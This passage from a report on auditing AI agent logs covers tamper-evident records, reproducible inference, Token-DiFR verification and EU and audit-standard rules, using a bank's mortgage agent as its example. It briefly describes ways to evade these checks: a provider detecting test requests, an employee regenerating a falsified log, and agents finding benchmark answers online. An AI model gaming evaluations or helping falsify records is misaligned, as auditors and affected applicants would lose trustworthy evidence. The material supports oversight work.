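Receipts can also be missing or false. An agent that contacts no outside service generates none, and a service could conspire with the operator to issue false ones. A transparency log can also leave out some of the receipts it holds, and the ones it returns will still verify. The owner can reduce the risk of omissions by searching several logs or downloading a whole log.

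The bank can check its log against the mail gateway's delivery records, the model provider's copies and the credit bureau's bills. It should do this routinely, before the provider deletes its copies. A search of the bank's own policy library may leave no outside record. In that case, the best available check is the library's access log, if a different team controls it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also suggest, for future work, that the agent's tools accept calls only through a gateway running on protected hardware, which can prove to outsiders that the gateway's code is unmodified. This would make bypassing the recorder much harder, but not impossible.

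### What protection costs and how rare it is

Published measurements suggest that protecting a log does not slow recording enough to justify leaving it unprotected. *AuditWeave* (2026), for example, found that hash-chained recording took 93 times as long as adding items to a plain list, but handled about 44,600 events per second on one processor core. The table gives times in microseconds (millionths of a second).

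| System | What the time covers | Time per event |
|---|---|---|
| *AuditWeave* | Recording in a hash chain | about 22 |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Recording with chain, Merkle trees and preparation of anchors | 48 (plain logging: 20) |
| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | All security checks for a request with one tool call | 174 |
| Figuera | Creating a signed, encrypted receipt | about 450 |
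| Nian and colleagues | Checking a tool call against policy before it runs, with signed logging | 8,300 |

These systems do different amounts of work on different computers, so the figures in the table aren't a fair ranking. The last figure mostly reflects work other than logging, including a network request and a policy check. A model call often takes a second or more, and the slowest of these systems adds less than 1% to a one-second call. The figures exclude the time to send a hash or receipt to an outside log, which software can do in the background. Storage also grows, from 272 to 512 bytes per event in the test by Bindschaedler and colleagues.

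Few agent systems report such protection, although it adds little overhead. Nian and colleagues found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches they surveyed. Dai and colleagues examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had append-only logs written by the framework itself, one of them with a checksum, and the other thirteen had nothing comparable. A language model made these judgements. A second model, from another company, gave the same judgement on 15 of the 16 frameworks and also passed none.

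Receipts are even rarer, because the services that would have to issue them gain little from doing so. Figuera reports that no service had adopted Sello as of May 2026. According to Halo-record's developer, Brian Kuan, its users are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out. He told Zorz that vendors adopt such logs because they help close sales.

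## Re-running a model to confirm what it produced

A log can contain false entries even if nobody has altered it. An auditor can test an entry by giving the recorded input to the same model again and comparing the new output with the recorded one. However, a language model can generate different text from the same input even when random sampling is turned off, so a mismatch does not necessarily mean the entry is false.

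### Four meanings of "reproducible"

| What has to match | A review it suits |
|---|---|
| The numbers: every score the model computes is identical to the last bit | Confirming that a server runs exactly the approved software |
| The text: every word is identical | A dispute over whether the model wrote a particular sentence |
| The conclusion: the wording may vary, but the decision doesn't | A complaint about a mortgage refusal |
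| The distribution: over many runs, each output occurs about as often as before | Checking whether a provider has swapped the model |

If the numbers are identical and the software makes the same random choices, the text and the conclusion are identical too. The reverse doesn't hold, because "decline" and "refuse" are different words for the same recommendation, and a model can generate identical notes from slightly different numbers. An unchanged model has the same distribution from week to week, although any two of its notes may differ.

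Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) formally define the strictest kind of reproducibility in *Vosti*. A system is deterministic if, on the same model, hardware and software, two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state for the random choices always get bit-for-bit identical scores and identical tokens, whatever else the server is doing. The definition doesn't require the answers to be right, so if an applicant was refused because the credit bureau returned the wrong person's file, a perfect re-run will refuse them again.

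The agent's conclusion matters more to the applicant's complaint than the wording does, and one re-run is not enough to test that conclusion. Suppose the bank re-runs the writing step 20 times with new seeds and the agent recommends refusal every time. The agent might still recommend approval in up to 14% of runs, because at that rate it would produce 20 refusals in a row about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). If the agent instead recommends approval in 8 of the 20 runs, the original refusal depended partly on luck, and the applicant would have a good argument against the decision even if the log is accurate.

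### Why identical requests differ at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the random choices drop out. But the scores themselves can vary. Computers usually store them as floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives this example:

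```
(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20  =  0
0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20)  =  0.1
```

Here 1e20 means a 1 followed by 20 zeros. In the first line, the computer drops the 0.1 because it has no room for it next to such a large number. The laboratory also added eight numbers whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip (GPU) and got identical results every time. The lab argues that the unpredictable order in which a GPU's many processors finish, a common explanation for varying outputs, is not the main cause.

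The server's workload changes between runs. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch. The small programs that run on the GPU, called kernels, split their sums differently for different batch sizes, because the fastest way to split a sum depends on the batch size. When the server is busy, the batch grows, which changes the order of addition and therefore the scores. The wording of the mortgage note could therefore depend on how many other people were using the server at 14:03 on 20 October.

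*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) lists other reasons a re-run can give different results, including differences in GPU type and software version. It also mentions mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. The choice of parts can depend on the other requests in the batch.

These differences are tiny and usually don't change which token has the highest score, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. Thinking Machines Lab asked the model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

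Queens is in New York City, so both versions are right about where Feynman was born. A reviewer who requires identical text would count the difference as a failure, while one who only wants the same facts would not.

One changed token usually changes what follows, because the model continues from its own text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then ran them again on a busy server. The two outputs for each request typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but soon after the first difference, few tokens matched at the same positions. A re-run is therefore more likely to reproduce a short mortgage note word for word than a long research report.

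### Making a server repeatable

The direct solution is to write kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which researchers call batch-invariant computation. Thinking Machines Lab used such kernels and got 1,000 identical answers about Feynman. It measured the slowdown on a much smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, by generating 1,000 outputs of about 100 tokens. Standard software took 26 seconds, the first repeatable version took 55, and a version with one improved kernel took 42.

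Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reported an average slowdown of 34% for the repeatable mode of SGLang, a widely used program for running models on servers. The mode accepts a seed with each request, so it can also repeat a run at a temperature above zero, such as the mortgage agent's run at 0.2.

Slower kernels affect every request in the batch, including those that don't need repeatable output. Gond and colleagues designed LLM-42 to avoid this. It generates tokens in the ordinary fast way, then checks them before releasing them to the user:

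1. The server generates a run of tokens, for example "the bank should refuse".
2. The same model processes these tokens again in a block of fixed size, so the order of addition is always the same.
3. If the check produces the same tokens, the server releases them.
4. If the check produces "decline" instead of "refuse", the server keeps "the bank should", adds "decline" and continues from there.

The server also replaces the intermediate results it stored in step 1 with those from the check, because small differences in them could affect later tokens. In the tests, the server regenerated at most 11% of the tokens, even when every request needed repeatable output.

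The customer requests this treatment for each request separately. Gond and colleagues measured what happens when one such request joins ten ordinary ones:

| Requests on the server | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 10 ordinary | 845 |
| 11 ordinary | 931 |
| 10 ordinary and 1 repeatable, SGLang's repeatable mode | 415 |
| 10 ordinary and 1 repeatable, LLM-42 | 911 |

Making a single request repeatable cut SGLang's speed by 56%, but LLM-42's by only about 2%. Gond and colleagues name safety audits as one of the uses that need repeatable output. A bank could require it for mortgage refusals but not for meeting summaries. If all requests need repeatable output, a different method may be better. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the standard kernels but controls the size and shape of the batches they receive. In tests on three large models, it processed 15% to 324% more tokens than batch-invariant software.

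As of late 2026, the two main open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, both have a repeatable mode, but operators have to switch it on. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the vLLM mode is still in beta, and its developers have tested it on models including DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 and OpenAI's open models.

These modes don't always work. Qin and colleagues processed the same text in different ways and compared the model's scores. They varied the batch, split the prompt, reused earlier calculations, and compared scores from generating a text with scores from reading it back. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed all 784 comparisons. On Gemma 3 4B, which is not on vLLM's list of tested models, the four vLLM and SGLang setups passed only 27% to 57%.

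The read-back comparison is especially relevant to audits because reading a finished text back is the quickest way to check a recorded output. On Llama 3.1 8B, one SGLang setup passed every test with different batches but only 3 of the 384 read-back comparisons. A difference in scores doesn't always change a word, but a bank should still test repeatability with its own model and hardware, using the same procedure an auditor will use later.

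Qin and colleagues also built a serving program, Vosti, and used software to prove that its design meets their definition. The proof assumes that components such as the compiler work correctly. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generated text faster than vLLM's repeatable mode but more slowly than SGLang's.

### Checking a recorded output with Token-DiFR

An auditor often has different hardware from the bank or its provider, so a re-run can't be expected to match the recorded output exactly. Karvonen and colleagues developed Token-DiFR to check whether the differences between the recorded output and a trusted re-run are small enough to be rounding errors.

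The method relies on how serving software makes its random choices. For each possible next token i, the software computes

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

and picks the token with the highest total. Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token, T is the temperature, and gᵢ is a random number known as Gumbel noise. The noise has a special distribution under which each token wins exactly as often as its probability requires. The numbers are not truly random, because the software computes them from the seed. An auditor with the same seed and sampling code therefore gets the same noise, and any remaining difference must come from the model's scores.

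The check then takes four steps:

1. The auditor feeds the recorded input and the whole recorded output into a trusted copy of the model, which computes the scores at every position.
2. The auditor regenerates the noise from the seed and adds it to the scores.
3. At each position, the auditor finds the token with the highest total and subtracts the total of the token in the record.
4. The auditor averages the results over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold.

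Step 3 gives the Token-DiFR score:

score = z(auditor's token) − z(recorded token)

The score is zero if the two tokens are the same. Suppose that at one position in the mortgage note the auditor gets these invented values, with T = 0.2:

| Token | Model's score | Noise | Total | Token-DiFR score if the record contains this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refuse | 4.90 | 0.9 | 5.08 | 0 |
| decline | 5.00 | 0.3 | 5.06 | 0.02 |
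| approve | 2.00 | 1.1 | 2.22 | 2.86 |

The auditor's token is "refuse". If the record contains "decline", the gap of 0.02 could easily be a rounding difference, but rounding would not explain a recorded "approve". The method caps very large scores so that one odd token can't dominate the average.

When checking a recorded note, the model predicts each word from the recorded words before it. An early difference therefore doesn't make the rest of the comparison useless, as it would if the auditor generated a new note and compared it with the recorded one. Checking the recorded text is also often three to five times as fast as generating a new note.

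To set the threshold, the auditor collects scores from honest runs on trusted setups, such as different types of GPU, and chooses a value that few of these scores exceed. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated their detectors at a false-alarm rate of 1%. *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses a related measure, the distance between the provider's run and an ideal run with full-precision arithmetic. Rounding errors alone produce distances within a predictable range, while a swapped or heavily compressed model produces much larger ones.

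Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Over 98% of the tokens matched exactly between provider and verifier. They then altered the provider's setup in several ways, including by compressing the model's parameters to 4 bits each, which saves money but can make the answers worse. Token-DiFR separated the compressed model from honest runs almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A wrong seed took 100 to 500 tokens to detect, and subtler compression of the model's working memory took 1,000 to 5,000.

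The test needs this many tokens because a slightly altered model still generates the same token more than 95% of the time. The mortgage note has 1,012 characters, or roughly 250 tokens, so an auditor who suspects that a cheaper model was used would need to pool several notes, and the result would apply to the whole pool. The test is better at detecting a problem with the service than at confirming that the expected model wrote a particular note.

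Re-running a model can also fail as a check when the hardware differs. For the largest of the three models, honest runs on different GPUs varied so much that the standard score couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. The score did detect this difference reliably when the verifier and provider used matching setups.

A simpler check measures only how probable the recorded tokens are on average, so it needs no seed. Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by adjusting a compressed model's temperature until its average matched the original model's, but Token-DiFR still detected the compression.

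### What the check needs

To run Token-DiFR, the auditor needs the exact input and output from the log, the seed, the temperature, any other sampling settings and the model version. The auditor can't use a note the officer has edited, because the model didn't generate the officer's changes.

The provider has to accept a seed, disclose its sampling code and make the model's weights (the parameters that define it) available. This is realistic for open models, but with closed models, whose weights are secret, only the provider can check its service. Karvonen and colleagues also did not evaluate speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which the model checks several proposed tokens at once.

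Temperature-zero requests need no seed, so a customer can use them to spot-check a company that hosts an open model. This finds honest mistakes, but a dishonest company could recognise such requests and use the advertised model only for them.

A provider willing to change its software can record compressed fingerprints of the model's internal values. These fingerprints revealed 4-bit compression after only two tokens. But they don't prove that the model generated the text, because a provider could write any text, run the model over it and record valid fingerprints.

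### Closed models

Customers of closed models have little control over repeatability. When OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023, it promised only "mostly deterministic outputs". Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, warns that answers may vary even if the seed and the identifier for the server's configuration are the same. A user on OpenAI's forum complained in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that the company's newer interface has no seed setting. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the model ignores the temperature setting, so customers can't set it to zero.

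An outsider can still check whether a service behaves like the advertised model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) does this by asking a model many times for a random number between 1 and 100. Each model picks some numbers more often than others, in a stable pattern that a substitute does not reproduce exactly. The method tests the distribution of outputs and needs neither the seed nor the weights. It identifies the model behind the service on the day of the test, so it can't show which model wrote a note last October.

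A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof could, in principle, let a provider show that it ran a particular model on a particular input without revealing the weights. But Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token output from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days, after about 23 days of preparation.

### Retired models

Even a willing provider may no longer run the model. OpenAI's GPT-5 version of 7 August 2025 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, about 16 months after the date in its name. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, but only two weeks for some preview versions. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using the model after the shutdown.

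Six months is enough time to re-run cases already in dispute, but it doesn't help an applicant who complains three years later. A bank should therefore re-run its open disputes before the shutdown and avoid preview models for decisions that people may challenge.

Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Preserved weights make a later re-run possible, but the commitment doesn't give auditors a right to one. The company would also need suitable software and hardware, and different versions could change the scores.

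With an open model, the bank can store the weights and serving software itself and record which hardware it used. This is a good reason to choose an open model for tasks that are likely to lead to disputes years later, even if a closed one is somewhat more accurate.

### Re-running an agent

An agent's run varies for more reasons than a single model call does. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, sort these reasons into layers. A search may return different passages, the scaffold may retry a call after a timeout, and a database may have changed. A seed fixes only the random choice of tokens, not the contents of a web page or database.

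In a recorded replay, the scaffold answers each tool call from the log instead of making a new call. The model then receives the same credit report as on 20 October, even if the bureau has since corrected it. In a live re-run, the agent makes real calls again. The two answer different questions:

| | Recorded replay | Live re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Would the agent write this note from what it received that day? | What would the agent do with this application now? |
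| Credit report | The stored copy | The bureau's current file |
| Main risk | The log may lack something the agent used | The result may differ because the world has changed |

In the case of the mixed-up credit file, a live re-run after the bureau's correction might produce a good recommendation, and the bank could then wrongly conclude that the agent had never made a mistake. A live re-run can also repeat real actions, such as a credit enquiry or a letter to the applicant, so it should use test versions of any tool that changes something.

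During a recorded replay, the agent may word its request to the bureau differently, in which case the log contains no reply to the new request. The replay software should stop and report the difference, because returning the old reply could hide it. Alternatively, the auditor can check each model call separately from its recorded input, so that a difference in the second call doesn't prevent a check of the fourth.

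Investigators can also change one item in a recorded replay to test what caused a harmful output.

Live re-runs of a research agent can differ considerably. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) sent the same open-ended cybersecurity question to Google's deep research agent ten times in April 2026. The typical report had about 5,300 words and cited 79 different web addresses. For each of the 45 pairs of reports, they measured their overlap by dividing the number of items in both reports by the number in at least one.

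The median was 0.12 for named things, such as organisations and products, and just over 0.01 for web addresses. Two reports with 79 addresses each would score about 0.01 if they shared only two. The agent was more consistent about well-known hacker groups and countries than about software products, where there are far more to choose from.

Pykälä and Kaski tested only one agent and one question, and a narrower question would probably give more stable results. They also could not tell how much of the variation came from the search and how much from the writing. Two different pages can support the same claim, so the reports may have agreed more than their sources did. But anyone who asked the question again to recover a lost report's sources would find almost none of them.

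### Whether an audit must rest on the original record

Some people argue that an audit has to rest on the record made at the time, because a re-run is a different event. They are right when the audit needs to establish what happened. For example, text generated a year later can't prove what was in the letter a loan applicant received. Even if the re-run reproduces the letter word for word, it doesn't show that a loan officer approved the original or that the bank sent it.

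Another advantage of a record is that server load doesn't affect the result of checking it. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, distinguish "record determinism" from "generation determinism". Checks on a fixed record, such as recomputing its hashes, should give the same result every time, even if the model never generates the same answer twice. In a very small test, two programs that their organisation wrote in different languages agreed on all six checks for each of two made-up records.

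A re-run can still provide evidence about the original event by testing whether the record is plausible, which matters because the record usually comes from the organisation under audit. Suppose someone at the bank adds the applicant's date of birth to the logged request to the credit bureau. If the auditor has the weights, the seed and the recorded input for the earlier model call that generated the request, Token-DiFR should give the added tokens high scores, unless the model was close to including the date anyway. The auditor would need to look at individual scores, because averaging could hide a few high ones. Karvonen and colleagues tested faulty models rather than edited records, so this check may be less reliable than their results suggest.

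If the serving software is fully repeatable and the auditor uses the same version on the same hardware, any difference between the original output and the re-run means the record or the setup is wrong. On an ordinary hosted service, wording normally varies between runs, so a difference in wording is almost no evidence of an error.

Even a match can't rule out a false record. Instead of typing in the date of birth by hand, a dishonest employee who can run the model could add an instruction to the recorded system prompt, run the model again, and save the new request with its seed. The false record would then pass the auditor's re-run, because the model did generate that request from that input. To expose it, the auditor would need the hash that the bank lodged in October or the bureau's own copy of the request.

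The bureau's copy would also show whether the date of birth got past the bank's privacy filter, which no re-run of the model can show.

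## What external auditors and the law require

The credit bureau's copy of the bank's request is better evidence than the bank's own log if the auditor gets it directly from the bureau. If the bank passes the copy on, the auditor first has to find out whether the bank changed it. An internal reviewer can often take a colleague's word on such points, but an external auditor has to inspect records, test samples and repeat some of the work, because people who have no reason to trust the bank will rely on the auditor's conclusion.

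Financial auditors have detailed rules on evidence. The PCAOB oversees the auditors of US listed companies, and its *AS 1105* defines what counts as evidence in an audit of a company's accounts. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023) is the Irish version of ISA 500, the international standard on the same subject. Neither standard was written for AI agents, but their tests for evidence apply well to agent logs, because logs, like accounts, come from the organisation under audit.

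### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

Both standards require evidence that is sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, meaning relevant to the claim under test and reliable. An auditor needs more evidence when the risk of error is higher and less when the evidence is better. More evidence does not make up for poor quality, so if the bank could have rewritten a log, checking more of its entries adds little.

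AS 1105 ranks evidence by reliability in general terms:

- Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it.
- The company's own information is more reliable if the company has effective controls over it.
- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that arrives through someone else.
- Original documents are more reliable than copies or converted files.

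The mixed-up credit file shows why relevance needs a separate test. The bureau is knowledgeable and independent of the bank, and IAASA lists credit history data among its examples of information from external sources. A report straight from the bureau would therefore rank high for reliability. But this report describes someone else, so it is irrelevant to whether the applicant missed two payments. An auditor who confirmed only that the report was authentic would still pass statement 3.

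The bank would probably hand over the report as an electronic file. AS 1105 requires the auditor to understand where the company got such a file and how it received, stored and processed it. The auditor then tests either the file for changes or the company's controls over it. This work should reveal any software that cuts off the last page of a long credit report.

The auditor has to evaluate whether information the bank produces itself, such as the log, is accurate, complete and detailed enough. A log that contains only hashes could be accurate and complete but lack the detail to show what the model read.

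When two sources disagree, the auditor has to do more work to resolve the conflict and consider what else it affects. If the bank's log includes the date of birth and the bureau's copy of the request doesn't, the auditor has reason to doubt the log's other entries too. Under ISA 500, management's refusal to make a statement the auditor asked for is also evidence.

### Inspecting, sampling and repeating the work

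Auditors may ask staff questions, but under both standards the answers alone are ordinarily not enough to show that a control works. AS 1105 describes seven procedures, and the table shows how each applies to the mortgage note.

| Procedure | Applied to the mortgage note | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Look in the log for approval of each search of the applicant's file | Whether the approver read the request |
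| Observation | Watch a loan officer check a note against its sources | How the officer works when nobody is watching |
| Inquiry | Ask the officer how they check missed payments | Whether the answer is true |
| Confirmation | Ask the bureau in writing what request it received and whose file it returned | Whether the agent relied on the report |
| Recalculation | Add $900 and $1,800 and divide by $6,000 | Whether the three figures are right |
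| Reperformance | Repeat the officer's check of all five statements from the saved sources | Whether the officer did the check at the time |
| Analytical procedures | Compare refusal rates between branches or months | Why a rate changed |

In a financial audit, reperformance means independently repeating work the company's staff did. Re-running the agent on its recorded inputs extends this idea to software.

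The auditor can test every note, pick particular notes, or take a sample. Picking the suspicious ones is a good way to find errors, but under AS 1105 the auditor can't project the results to the rest. A random sample does allow this. If a share p of the bank's notes lack an approval, the chance that n random notes all have one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the sample size:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

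An auditor who checks 59 random notes and finds an approval for each can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the notes lack one. Almost 500 of the bank's 10,000 notes a year could still lack one. Lowering the limit to 1% takes a sample of 299 notes, and lowering it to 0.2% takes 1,497. But software can check all 10,000 log entries for missing approvals, and AS 1105 mentions full examination as an option where automation is effective. The auditor can then keep the sample for questions that need a person to read the documents.

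The source of the sample also matters. AS 1105 separates the claim that recorded events happened from the claim that the records are complete. The auditor tests the first by picking log entries and looking for the refusal letters they describe, and the second by picking letters that applicants received and looking for the matching log entries.

ISA 500 warns that some electronic information may not be retrievable after a certain period, so the auditor may have to ask the company to retain it or test it while it is still available. If the model provider deletes prompts after 30 days, an auditor who visits once a year has to ask for retention well in advance.

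The IAASB, the international board that issues ISA 500, is revising the standard. Its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) includes a new definition of audit evidence to suit digital records, and the board is taking comments until 15 December 2026. The board chose general principles over rules for particular technologies, so it is unlikely to give auditors of AI systems a list of log fields. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets the last quarter of 2027 as the target for the final text.

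### A file that an outsider can follow

Auditors also have to keep records of their own work. Under PCAOB's *AS 1215*, in the version that takes effect on 15 December 2026, an audit file must let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. This auditor is someone who knows auditing and has studied the industry, so a bank's audit file doesn't need to explain basic terms such as "mortgage". PCAOB based its original proposal for this test on the US government's auditing standards. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when.

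The bank could apply the same test to its file on the refused applicant. The note alone fails. With the log entry and the saved documents, an outsider can see what the model received and which officer requested the note, but the entry does not show whether anyone compared the five statements with their sources. The file passes only if it also records who made that comparison, on what date, against which versions, and what they did about any mismatch.

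Other rules in AS 1215 would help too. Auditors must keep significant information that contradicts their final conclusion. A bank that followed this rule would keep a lender's letter admitting that it recorded a missed payment by mistake, even if the officer still refused the mortgage. The audit team must complete the file within 14 days of the report's release. After that, nobody may delete anything, and each addition must carry a date, a name and a reason. If the file doesn't show that the team did the work, a spoken explanation is not enough to prove it. By that standard, an officer saying a year later that they had opened the credit report would not be enough to prove that they did.

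A file can contain every fact and still be hard for an outsider to follow. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery et al., 2026) describes reviews of language models at the French bank BNP Paribas. When one reviewer asked which tests had produced a model's score of 0.50 for disclosing that it is an AI, someone had to scan a 209-line log to find the ten responses behind the score. Staff also wrote the release documents after the test run, so a document could stop matching the tests if someone reran them.

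Their solution is a dashboard that links each score to its run, its tests and a sample of the model's answers. In a study with ten people, participants took an average of 56 seconds to answer a factual question with the raw files and 30 seconds with the dashboard. They were mostly research staff rather than compliance reviewers, and all used the two formats in the same order, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

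### Which logs EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires record-keeping for systems it classes as high-risk. Some are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of those products. Others have sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as evaluating people's creditworthiness. The bank's mortgage agent would therefore almost certainly be covered if the bank lent to people in the EU. The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only prepare for a human decision. This exemption excludes systems that profile people, and assessing an applicant's finances is a form of profiling.

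Article 12 concerns what a system must be able to record. According to the text in European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must technically allow the automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

1. identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
2. helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market
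3. helping the deployer monitor it in use.

The article lists minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The provider of a mortgage agent has to work out which events are relevant.

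Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

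Companies have to keep only the logs "under their control". A vendor that hosts the agent may have the prompts while the bank has the approvals, and neither has to keep the other's part. If the bank refuses a mortgage applicant on 20 October, the six-month minimum ends on 20 April. The applicant may complain much later, so six months is hard to defend as an appropriate period for a mortgage, but the Act gives no other figure.

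### What applies in December 2026

None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation did not change their wording.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's remaining rules, apart from those for high-risk systems |
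| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without consent; the duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 12, 19 and 26 for the uses in Annex III, including credit |
| 2 August 2028 | The same articles for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

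Except for those used by public authorities, systems already on the market when the rules start are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model was on the market before then. A vendor that sells its first mortgage agent in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design without meeting the logging rules. However, agents change often, and it is unclear from the amended article whether replacing the underlying model is a significant design change.

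For AI in regulated products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where product law already gives equal protection. It can then limit some of the Act's requirements, including Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26.

Even in 2027, the Act will not require an outside audit of the mortgage agent. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require assessment by an independent body, so the provider of a credit system assesses its own compliance. The European Union gave its AI Office stronger powers, and the Office may order a company to retain data and explain its systems, and may appoint independent auditors. But it mainly supervises companies that build systems on their own general-purpose models, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. A national authority supervises a bank that uses another company's model.

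### Two draft standards for logging

Companies will need more detail than Article 12 contains, and two draft standards are meant to supply it. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, covers AI system logging. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 was at the final draft stage and that prEN 18229-1 was at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment and vote. Smith explains that the international standard provides the technical content, and the European one refers to it and maps it to the AI Act.

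That mapping matters legally because once the EU publishes a reference to a European standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act. A bank that followed only the international standard would have good logs but would not get this presumption. Until both standards are final, a provider has to decide for itself which events are "relevant", and an auditor may reasonably disagree.

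### What the law leaves open

The rules for audit files are more than twenty years old, and they are much stricter than the AI Act's rules for logs.

| Question | AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | AS 1215 |
|---|---|---|
| What must the record contain? | Events relevant to the three purposes | Enough for an experienced outsider to follow the work |
| How long must someone keep it? | An appropriate period, at least six months | Seven years |
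| May anyone delete entries? | No specific rule within the retention period beyond the duty to keep logs | Not after the file is complete |
| How may people add to it later? | No specific rule | With a date, a name and a reason |
| What about evidence against the conclusion? | No specific rule | The auditor must keep it |

Part of the difference is reasonable, because an audit firm keeps one file for each audit, while an AI service may produce a million logs a day, many of them full of personal data. Keeping the full text of every run for seven years would conflict with the aim of holding no more personal data than necessary. But a mortgage refusal is more like an audit opinion than a casual chat, because other people act on it and may challenge it years later.

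The three articles require logs but not grounded answers. An agent that writes notes without citations can comply as long as the system records the relevant events. Article 15 separately requires an appropriate level of accuracy, but as the loan officer's case showed, an accurate system can still produce notes that nobody can check.

The articles also don't require reproducibility. They don't mention seeds or sampling settings, and they don't oblige a provider to keep an old model available, so a company could have perfect logs of a model that no longer exists.

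Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions, such as credit applicants, a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not to the system's log. An honest explanation can still repeat an error from the credit report, so the applicant may need a regulator or a court to get the underlying records.

### Auditing test scores through logs

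Outsiders also audit claims about what a model can do. These claims usually rest on benchmark scores. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that nobody should trust such a score without examining the logs behind it.

A benchmark score can give the wrong impression. Some agents found the answers to security tests in online blogs. A scoring bug in another benchmark understated the ability of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Even a correct score may not carry over to real work, since the maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the solutions that pass SWE-Bench, a programming test. A good overall score can also hide costly mistakes, such as refunds of more than double the right amount.

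Their main case is τ-Bench Airline, a test of customer service agents with 50 tasks. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow the airline's policy. The score, pass^5, estimates how likely an agent is to succeed at a task five times out of five. If the agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, its score for that task is

pass^5 = C(c, 5) / C(n, 5)

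where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five attempts out of n. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts gets 126/252, or 50%, so a single failure is expensive.

Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those where stronger agents did relatively worse, since that suggests a faulty task. They then gave two AI judges the instructions, the log, the agent's submission and the official answer, but not the official result, and asked whether the agent should have passed. Finally, they checked each question by hand.

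A review found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing all 25 raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

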